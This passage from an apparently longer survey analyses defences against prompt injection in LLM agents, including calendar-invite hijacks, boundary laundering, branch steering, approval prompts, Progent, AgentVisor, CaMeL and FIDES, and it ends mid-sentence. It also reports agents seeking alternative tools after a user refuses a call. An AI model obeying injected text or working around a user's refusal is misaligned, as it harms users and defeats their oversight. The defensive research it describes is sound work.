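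Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show the same effect. Injections tailored to one task succeeded in 4.5 percent of runs, and general-purpose ones in 4.7 percent. But the tailored injections' successes were concentrated on fewer task combinations. They succeeded at least once on about 14 percent of the combinations, compared with 30 percent for the general-purpose ones.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ stays constant. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise $p$, while a defender can lower it by blocking a suspicious sender or retraining a filter after the first few attempts. Repeating identical text adds little to the attacker's chance of success if the model responds in nearly the same way each time.

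For an attacker who targets many people at once, the expected number of victims may matter more than the chance of getting at least one. With $n$ targets and a probability $p$ of success on each, the expected number is $np$, whether or not the attempts are independent. If an invitation reaches 10,000 users and each assistant has a 0.2 percent chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 20. Dependence affects only how the actual number varies around that average. For example, the same text might work on nobody one month and on hundreds of people after a model update.

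The average can also hide large differences between products. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while attacks on the same model in a graphical interface eventually succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A developer needs attack success rates for the environment where the agent will run, measured over a realistic number of attempts.

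### Whether developers expect to solve it

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). It had just given the Atlas browser agent a new adversarially trained model after its own testers found a new class of attacks. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also conceded the problem may never be fully solved. The Astra card describes the model as OpenAI's most robust so far against prompt injection but does not claim that it is immune.

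Anthropic's position has become more optimistic as its results have improved. When the attack success rate was 1 percent, PYMNTS described it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. By July 2026, The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 was nearly immune to injections in the company's own software. That claim doesn't cover agents that other companies build on the same model with different tools and safeguards. Gavish doesn't expect Google to solve injection once and for all, and he describes the hardening of Gemini as one layer of defense alongside user confirmation and rules on which tools can run after others.

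None of the three companies relies on the model alone. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access, which limits what an injected command can do if the model obeys it.

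## Which checks at the moment of a call stop a hijacked one?

A tool call caused by injected text does nothing until the dispatcher runs it. Before then, ordinary code can refuse the call, ask the user to confirm it, or check it against a list of permissions. Choosing the rule is hard because a hijacked call to open a window has the same form as one the user wanted.

### Four rules for an assistant like Gemini

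The simplest defence that Nassi and colleagues proposed after their calendar attacks is to detect @-mentions by searching the text that agents receive and return for the @ sign. This would have caught the event title that opened the window. It wouldn't have caught the title that opened Zoom, which contained no @-mention, although the paper lists the check as a defence against that class of attack. The ServiceNow attack didn't name an agent either. The check takes little compute, but every email address contains an @, so an ordinary guest list could trigger it. Searching only for an @ followed by the name of an installed agent would reduce the false alarms.

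A stricter rule stops the assistant from starting any new agent after a tool has returned outside data. The dispatcher needs to know only which tools have run and which agent the next call belongs to, so the attacker's wording doesn't matter. How long the bar lasts does matter. If $C_i$ is the outside content retrieved at step $i$, the bar could apply under either of two conditions:

$$\text{this turn only: } C_t \neq \emptyset \qquad\qquad \text{whole conversation: } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ for some } i \le t.$$

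The one-turn version fails against delayed invocation, as Google's early block on the Workspace extension did. The longer version would stop the window attack, but it would also stop the flight request from the first section. Listing the user's appointments brings in titles that other people wrote, so the assistant could no longer start the email agent to find the flight. The rule also doesn't stop the calendar agent from deleting events, since that agent is already running.

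The assistant could also limit how many calls may follow one request. Nassi and colleagues propose that a single response may start only one agent, and that the user must confirm each further tool this agent uses. This would interrupt an injection that tries to search a mailbox and send out the results in a single response. It would not have stopped the attack on the window, which needed only one agent per message. It would also interrupt the harmless flight request, which needs two agents and three calls.

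The most ambitious proposal is to plan the next call twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user to confirm if the results differ:

$$\mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ I_u,\ H,\ C) \neq \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ I_u,\ H,\ \emptyset).$$

An application can run the model with and without the outside data and compare the calls it plans. If the user asks for a summary and the model plans to send an email only when it has read the inbox, the inbox is the likely cause. But the two plans will also differ in the flight example, because the departure time comes from the airline's email. Comparing only tool names would avoid that false alarm but miss an attack that changes a recipient. For delayed invocation, the application would also have to remove the outside data from the history $H$, because $C$ is empty by then. The check also requires a second run of the model, and two runs sometimes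 differ by chance.

Nassi and colleagues didn't test this comparison, but Ying and colleagues tested a related check called MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked and looks for calls the agent makes anyway. Against the strongest of seven injection styles, MELON reduced attack success from 45.1 to 1.0 percent. The agent then completed only 35.4 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 57.7 percent under the same attack with no defence, partly because the whole task stops when MELON detects an injection.

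### Where "very low to medium" comes from

Nassi and colleagues estimate that these four rules, combined with separate contexts for the agents, would lower the risk of their 14 scenarios to between very low and medium. They based this estimate on their own scoring, not on an experiment.

The estimate is also fragile. It keeps the impact of each attack the same and changes only the six likelihood scores. With the defences in place, they score the attacker's equipment and expertise at 1 each, the window of opportunity at 3, knowledge and preparation time at 0, and user interaction at 2:

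$$L = \frac{1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2}{6} \approx 1.17.$$

An average score below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely". Under the paper's own risk table, all six medium threats, including opening the window and streaming video of the user, would then become high. If a laptop turned out to be enough for the attack, the equipment score alone would rise from 1 to 3.

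The paper gives the same six scores for all five classes of attack, although it lists five defences against automatic agent invocation and only one against tool misuse. The estimate therefore can't show how much any one rule contributes, and it isn't a sound basis for choosing between rules.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit for the whole session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

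- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three and the agent can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, it shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

An assistant that reads a calendar and controls a home has all three properties. Strangers can send invitations, the calendar is private, the home is a sensitive system, and opening a window changes something in the world. Its developer would have to give up one of the three.

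| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only events from the user or approved senders | Help with invitations from anyone else |
| B | It runs with a test calendar and a simulated home | Nearly everything the assistant is for |
| C | It reads the calendar but needs approval for any change | Automatic control of the home |

Checking each agent separately can miss a combined system that has all three properties. A read-only calendar agent has A and B, and a home agent that reads no outside text has B and C. Each passes on its own, but if an orchestrator carries text from one to the other, the combined system has A, B and C. The developer has to count the properties of every agent that the text can reach.

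The rule handles delayed invocation better than a one-turn block does, because once a stranger's invitation is in the session, property A still applies when the user later says thanks. Running home commands in a fresh session would separate them from the invitation, as long as the new session doesn't inherit memories that injected text has altered. Allowing only approved senders is a weaker safeguard, because some attackers know the user.

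Meta says that its rule deterministically reduces the severity of the risk, but that a design which follows it can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning. Removing property C is the only option that keeps most of the calendar and home assistant product, and it depends on the user's approval.

### What people approve

Approval prompts are already common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of 21 production agents. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and four of them interrupted the user with frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. OpenAI's current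 help page describes looser settings for some apps. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, the researchers couldn't set any permissions for the browser.

A permission prompt protects the user only if it gives them a reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right, the tool is permitted and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

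Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's decisions improve when the prompt includes more information. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four prompt designs and 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
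| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further, because the 95 percent interval for the difference between the last two rows runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The study had only 20 people per design, and its analysis was exploratory. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the test were unsafe, whereas in ordinary use such requests would be rare and people would probably pay less attention.

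The better prompts also took at least twice as long to answer as the shortest one. That may be acceptable once a day, but a single coding task can produce dozens of prompts, according to Wang, Li and Tian. People respond by clicking "always allow", which permanently widens what the agent can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The reports aren't a sample of all agent use, so they can't show how often approval fails.

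*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. This is a reason to distrust systems that learn a user's preferences from earlier clicks, because they could turn a tired user's habit into a standing permission. Delegating work may also shift users' attention from whether something is safe to whether it is done, according to *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of deception through compromised agents.

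A confirmation prompt that reads "Open the living-room window?" states the action accurately but omits the reason for it. A user who has just said thanks might notice something wrong, but one who has asked the assistant to prepare the house for the evening might not. If the prompt added that the request followed an event title from an unknown sender, the user would have evidence for judging it.

The model alone can't supply that explanation, because forged data can mislead it about its own reasons, as happened with the coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked. Hossain and colleagues had separate software record the agent's calls and track which files went into which others. Because the software works from what the agent did, a persuasive explanation can't hide the source of a file. In a separate test, however, the software detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and a prompt can't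 warn about a violation the software missed.

Refusing a call may not stop the attack either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. If the refusal covers only one call, the agent can still try to get the same result with another tool. Some of the agent teams in the study by Triedman and colleagues similarly worked around a refusal.

### Permissions for one task

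Least privilege is the security principle of giving each program only the access it needs. For agents, this usually means giving each one a fixed list of tools, so a calendar agent can't send money even if an attacker has completely fooled it. Once someone has set up the list, it puts little burden on the user. But it can't stop the window attack, because opening windows is part of the home agent's job. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had the same problem without an attacker, when agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked.

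Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, set permissions for each task instead. Their system checks every call against rules on the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the work goes on. A conventional program called an SMT solver, which decides whether logical conditions can be met, then determines whether a change would allow any new calls. If $P_i$ is the set of calls allowed at step $i$, the system guarantees

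$$P_{i+1} \subseteq P_i \quad \text{unless someone approves the change.}$$

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that a friend has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model that writes the agent's rules proposes letting it read mail and post to Slack. The user must approve this because it expands the agent's permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts to that name only, which takes effect automatically because it narrows the rules. One of the recent messages contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the order leads the model to propose permission to forward mail, that would be another expansion, which the user can refuse.

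Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. They also applied one set of permissions to a whole team of seven agents built with AutoGen, which stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that had worked without it. Those attacks came from AgentDojo, so the result doesn't show how Progent would handle the fake error messages that hijacked other AutoGen teams.

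These figures need some care because every expansion was approved automatically in the main tests. The low rates therefore depended on the model proposing sensible rules, not on the guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly argues that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that rules written by a model depend on that model filtering out malicious instructions.

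Automatically refusing expansions made attacks succeed less often, but the to-do list task would fail at its second step. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer had far fewer decisions to make than someone who approves every call. These were the difficult decisions, though, where something the agent read had changed what it was trying to do. The volunteers in the approval study would be a better guide than a careful reviewer to how most users would handle them.

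Progent should block the window attack, because a question about this week's events gives it no reason to allow calls that control the home. It can't help when the task permits the harmful call. This may happen when a forged comment presents a stranger's command as the requested fix. Progent also doesn't cover agents that click on a screen, or attacks that only change the agent's written answer.

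### A second model that audits each call

AgentVisor, the defence from Ying and colleagues, uses another language model to judge whether a proposed call fits the request. The auditor doesn't receive the email or web page that the agent has read. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history, and makes three checks in order:

1. Is this tool suitable for the assistant's role?
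2. Does the call serve the user's goal or a legitimate step towards it?
3. Do the arguments match the people, places and limits that the user specified?

If a call fails a check, the auditor sends back the reason, and the agent gets one chance to revise the call. In tests, agents under indirect attack completed 66.7 percent of their tasks when they could revise, but 13.3 percent when the auditor only blocked bad calls. However, the application runs the revised call without another audit, so a second bad call would get through.

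The table gives the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. "Under attack" refers to the strongest of the seven injection styles.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 57.7% | 85.0% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 0.3% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| A DeBERTa classifier, which scans for injections | 3.6% | 19.8% | 40.0% |
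| AgentVisor | 0.7% | 63.8% | 85.0% |

Spotlighting stopped slightly more attacks than AgentVisor, but it reduced task completion even when there was no attack. AgentVisor did not, and it let the agent complete more tasks under the strongest attack. It lowered completion under some weaker attacks, for example from 76.2 to 65.2 percent against a plain injected order. It also made ordinary tasks take about 1.4 times as long, 9.1 seconds instead of 6.5.

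The audit would probably catch the window attack, since opening a window serves no goal in a conversation about appointments. It also addresses messages sent to the wrong recipient, which a list of tool names can't catch. When the researchers removed the third check, indirect attacks succeeded in 8.9 percent of cases. But the audit uses the history to determine which people and facts are legitimate, so a forged fact in the history could pass all three checks.

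Ying and colleagues tested only handwritten attacks. Some were meant to persuade the auditor to skip its checks, and none of these succeeded, but an attacker who can revise an injection after each failure would be a harder test. The auditor is also a model, so it can't offer the kind of guarantee that Progent gives when someone reviews the expansions. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for letting users control agents' permissions and looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieved all three.

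### Checks inside the tool

The tool can make a final check after the dispatcher has accepted the call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there, so companies also need to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. In an indirect injection, though, the agent is acting on behalf of the victim, who usually has permission, so a hijacked call can still pass.

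The tool can still enforce limits that don't depend on the reason for the call. A window controller could refuse to open anything while the burglar alarm is on, and a mail service could refuse to send certain files outside the company. These limits apply to every agent that uses the tool, including one whose developer forgot to add checks. They don't stop harmful requests that fall within them, and they sometimes block legitimate ones, such as when the user wants fresh air with the alarm on. Checking that the call came from the model doesn't help, because a hijacked call also comes from the model.

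A tool can also make mistakes easier to undo. Nassi and colleagues suggest telling users about every completed action and giving them a button to reverse it. They also suggest a countdown before some actions, during which the user can cancel, but they left this out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Reversal works reasonably well for a deleted appointment or a boiler setting, but not for an email that a stranger has already read. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the approval prompt whether an action can be undone, and reserving stronger warnings or a second confirmation for those that can't. An application could then interrupt people less often about lights and calendar entries, leaving them more attention for requests to use the camera or send email.

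## Can the allowed calls be fixed before untrusted text is read?

Most of the checks described so far judge a call after the model has proposed it, and by then the model has often read the attacker's text. An application can instead settle which calls a request may use before it fetches anything a stranger could have written. The permitted set $P$ then depends on only two of the four inputs to the agent's choice:

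$$P = \pi(I_{\text{sys}},\ I_u), \qquad T_t \in P \cup \{\emptyset\}\ \text{ for every } H_{t-1} \text{ and } C_t.$$

Here $\pi$ is the planner, usually a language model. An email or an event title can still affect what happens within $P$, but can't add a call to $P$.

In the Gemini example, a question about this week's events led the assistant to open a window. A planner that has seen only that question needs one tool call, to list the events, and then a reply. The application then fetches the events, including the one with the attacker's title. If a model then emits a call to open a window, the dispatcher refuses it because it isn't in $P$, however the title is worded.

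The real attack took effect only when the user said thanks. That message starts a new plan. If the planner reads the whole conversation, including the old event titles, the attacker's text is in $H$ and can shape the new plan. The rule therefore protects the user only if the planner sees earlier results as placeholders. It could still handle "move the second one to Friday" by referring to the second item of a list it can't read.

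### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using placeholders in this way. His design has two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. A request to summarise the latest email works like this:

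1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model receives only the two names. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

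He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks text to the privileged model removes the protection. He also warned against feeding one model's output into another. The attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering later got past individually protected agents this way.

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap in the design two years later. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and injected text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant would then send the document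 to the attacker, even though it made only the calls the user wanted.

### CaMeL's interpreter

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to close this gap. It keeps the two models and adds a check on where each argument came from. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For the request in the first section, to show today's calendar and add the flight, the program might look like this:

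```
events = calendar.list("today")
mail   = email.search("flight confirmation")
flight = quarantined_model("Find the departure date and time", mail)
calendar.create("Flight", flight)
show(events)
```

The planner writes every line of the plan before the application opens the mailbox. The plan already includes the mailbox search, so the search can run after the calendar lookup. A ban on starting new agents would have blocked that search.

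CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records which values each new value came from. Because `flight` was derived from `mail`, which came from outside, the interpreter treats `flight` as coming from outside too. Tags called capabilities record a value's source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against that tool's policy. A policy for email might allow known recipients and require the user's approval for any other. If an attacker replaced Bob's address in the notes, the interpreter would ask the user before sending the email. A calendar policy could accept times from an email, because a wrong appointment does little damage.

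Willison described CaMeL as the first mitigation he had seen that claimed to give strong guarantees. The guarantees come from the interpreter and the policies, while the quarantined model is as easy to fool as before.

The CaMeL researchers say their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues have newer results from their multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded on each model. In the last column, the agents also use multi-CaMeL, which tracks where data came from as it passes between agents.

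| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL helps it. But the Gray Swan results in Anthropic's system card showed that GPT-5.5 isn't immune to injection. For a model like this, CaMeL's value is in what it guarantees against attacks that aren't in any benchmark yet.

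On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points across all five models and 0.85 points for those two. Stronger models therefore seem to cope better with planning in advance, though a 13-point loss is still large.

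Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on arguments, so their figures measure the drawbacks of fixed plans alone. A system set up this way would still let the meeting notes change Bob's address.

### Simpler patterns for narrower agents

An agent with one job may not need a custom interpreter. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They propose six patterns that give up some generality so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action after an agent reads it.

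| Pattern | What the application does | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of calls, then reads results and fills in the details | Change the arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no, for a later step to combine | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
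| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt what the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt once it has served to form a query | Influence the query but not the wording of the reply |

The last pattern mainly defends against direct injection. A customer's message that tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount can influence the search for offers, but the model that writes the quote never receives it.

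Map-reduce suits jobs with many documents. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, an instruction hidden in any of them could make it send other files elsewhere. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file labelled as an invoice and sent to accounts, but could do the same by writing a fake invoice.

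Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten example applications. These are design exercises and don't include measured attack rates, but the arguments are simple enough for a developer to check against a particular product.

### Plans that cover several agents

Multi-CaMeL prevents boundary laundering by splitting every request between agents into a message and a set of variables. In one test, the user wanted feedback on Dora's website sent to her on Slack. With ordinary CaMeL, the orchestrator put the feedback into its instruction to the Slack agent, including anything the website's author had planted in it. With multi-CaMeL, the instruction refers only to "the provided content", and the feedback is in a variable that the Slack agent's planner can't read. The interpreter enforces the split by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output.

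ControlValve, another defence for agent systems, restricts the order in which agents can call each other. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes two stages. First, a language model uses only trusted information to draw a graph of the permitted sequences of agent calls, and writes a plain-English rule for each step from one agent to the next. Then, as the agents work, ordinary code checks every action against the graph, and a second language model judges whether the action obeys the rule for that step.

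A graph for the calendar question would contain no route to the home agent, so the code would refuse the window call before it reached the judge. In a system that needs both agents, the graph would contain that route, and the judge, a language model that can make mistakes, would have to decide whether to allow the call. If the first model includes routes the task doesn't need, they remain available for the whole task.

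*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates apps that don't trust each other. Each app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own language model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request and decides which apps to use. When one app requests help from another, the hub supplies a fixed format for the request and the response. Ordinary code relays the messages and drops any that don't fit the format, and the user has to consent to the exchange. The hub also compares the app's request with its own plan and adds a warning to the consent dialog if the two don't match.

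Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks, with GPT-4 as the model. Without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent led to a consent dialog, always with a warning. The test didn't measure how people would respond to these dialogs, so the 7.6 percent isn't an attack success rate. The approval study by Hossain and colleagues suggests that some users would consent despite the warning.

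Isolation had only minor drawbacks in this test. Both systems gave correct final answers in 95 percent of tasks where apps had to work together, and isolation added less than 30 percent delay for three quarters of the queries. But the design only stops an attack from spreading between apps. Wu and colleagues don't address attacks within a single app, so a malicious email can still make the email app misuse its own tools. This is also why IsolateGPT did little against forged data in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

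### Where planning first breaks down

Some requests can't be planned before the untrusted text is read. If a user asks an assistant to complete a to-do list that a friend has emailed, the planner can't know which tools it will need until it reads the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such requests are rare for email and calendar assistants, because untrusted data shouldn't normally decide which actions they take. Even "tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday" needs only a loop over names that the agent will look up later. Fixing the calls in advance is more limiting for an agent that answers questions from a database, because it normally looks at the first results, decides whether they answer the question, and writes another query if they don't.

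Most of the harmless tasks that failed under CaMeL, with or without the multi-agent version, failed for this reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues found tasks where only a tool's result showed that another step was needed. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The calling agent had written its program in advance and continued without noticing the substitution. Planning first also requires more documentation. The planner has to know the format of a tool's results before it sees any, so the researchers had to add these formats to every tool description.

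A planner can recover some flexibility by including branches, such as "if the flight is already on the calendar, don't add it". The attacker can then choose among the branches, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. A program with $b$ yes-or-no tests on untrusted data has at most $2^b$ paths through those tests, and the planner wrote all of them. This limits the attacker but doesn't make every path safe. If a user asks the assistant to open the window whenever the calendar contains a heatwave notice, that request puts the call in $P$, and a stranger can then open the window by sending such a notice.

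False data is a problem even without branches. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file-organising assistant that has committed to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could make the assistant use these harmless-looking commands to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. In the flight example, a fake confirmation email would put a fake flight on the calendar. CaMeL's labels help only if a policy can distinguish acceptable sources from unacceptable ones, and the tests by Choi and colleagues showed that the strictest policies stop an agent from completing many ordinary tasks.

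Somebody also has to write those policies. The CaMeL paper lists this among the reasons prompt injection isn't solved, along with user fatigue from repeated approval requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permissions system, and is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about policies.

Conseca, another research system, has a language model write a policy for each task from trusted context alone. This saves the user work, but Conseca checks each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that a planner misled by injected text could propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together do damage.

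The interpreter can also label data wrongly. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a refund. If the variable stays at "no", that reveals the email didn't mention one, but CaMeL's interpreter may still label the value as trusted because no outside text was copied into it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so their current software can fall short of the guarantee they prove for the design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse in advance. It recommends a small language built for security, with simple conditions and loops that have a fixed limit.

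All these designs also depend on which inputs they treat as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, and Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the descriptions of apps. A poisoned tool description would therefore reach the planner before it wrote its plan, and separating instructions from retrieved data would not protect against it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) nevertheless favours this general approach over relying on the model. It expects three mechanisms to eliminate a large fraction of attacks: separating instructions from data, generating least-privilege policies, and tracking information flow. It says researchers must first solve open problems in applying them.

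### A separate context for each ChatGPT app

ChatGPT's apps share one conversation, so an attractions app could change the city in a later hotel search. Wang and colleagues propose giving each app its own context. When the user needs an app, the platform would start a fresh context containing a summary of the relevant part of the conversation. Anything the app writes to the model would stay in that context. When the app finishes, a mediator would inspect its result before adding it to the main conversation. The model that calls the hotel app would then no longer read the attractions app's message about Osaka.

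Wang and colleagues conclude that the return path remains "fundamentally porous" even in the ideal version of their own proposal. When two Android apps communicate, the operating system checks the caller's identity and permissions, then passes the message on without acting on its content. A ChatGPT app, however, returns ordinary language, which the mediator has to read to decide whether it is safe. For example, a list of hotels might include a remark that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. No fixed rule can distinguish this from a helpful note, so a language model has to judge, and the remark may influence that model too.

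Typed return values answer part of this objection. Wang and colleagues write that natural-language results have no type system or schema, but much of what apps return could have one. A hotel's price is a number, its availability is yes or no, and its identifier can follow a fixed pattern. Ordinary code can check all of these without a language model. If the planner sees $m$ fields, each with at most $k$ possible values, an attacker who controls them can present it with no more than

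$$k^m$$

different results. With two yes-or-no fields, that is four, and a developer can work out what the assistant would do in each case. Nobody can do this for a paragraph of free text.

Hotel names and descriptions would still be free text, but the planner doesn't always have to read them. It can sort the hotels by price and have the application display their names, as in the Dual LLM pattern. If the user asks which hotel sounds quietest, a quarantined model can read the reviews and return one identifier from the list. A dishonest review might get the wrong hotel chosen, but it couldn't start another app. The objection therefore holds only for text the planner has to understand, not for everything an app returns.

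But a value can have the correct type and still be false. An attractions app could put "Osaka" in a field for the user's destination, and it would pass as a valid city. To prevent this, the platform would have to bar the app from setting that field. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar check for future work, in which each app declares the purpose of its data and the mediator rejects any data that doesn't fit.

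Some data types are also less safe than they look. A valid web address can contain a summary of a private conversation, as the early attack on ChatGPT's image display showed. Wu and colleagues mention web addresses, along with dates and whole numbers, as data that software might check without involving the user, but checking an address requires a list of permitted sites as well as a format.

### Products that use these designs

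In August 2026, a practitioner at the security company Sophos wrote in SC Media that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. Two experimental features from Microsoft and GitHub may be partial exceptions.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, now included FIDES. FIDES gives every piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may see it. Derived content takes the most restrictive labels of its sources. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks whether the tool accepts the current labels.

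FIDES starts the agent with a set of permitted calls that shrinks as the agent reads less trusted or more private material, so it doesn't require a complete plan in advance. Retrieved text can therefore remove calls but not add any, unless a person approves an exception. If a developer prohibited calls to the window control after the agent had read untrusted content, reading a stranger's event title would block those calls. They would remain blocked after the later "thanks", provided the application kept the "untrusted" label from one message to the next.

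By default, FIDES also hides untrusted results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined model without tools, so it includes a version of the Dual LLM pattern. The quarantined model can answer single prompts but can't hold a longer exchange.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how labels can also prevent an honest mistake. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread mail. Priya has sent him confidential sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about sales. Once the agent has read both emails, the people who may read its reply are

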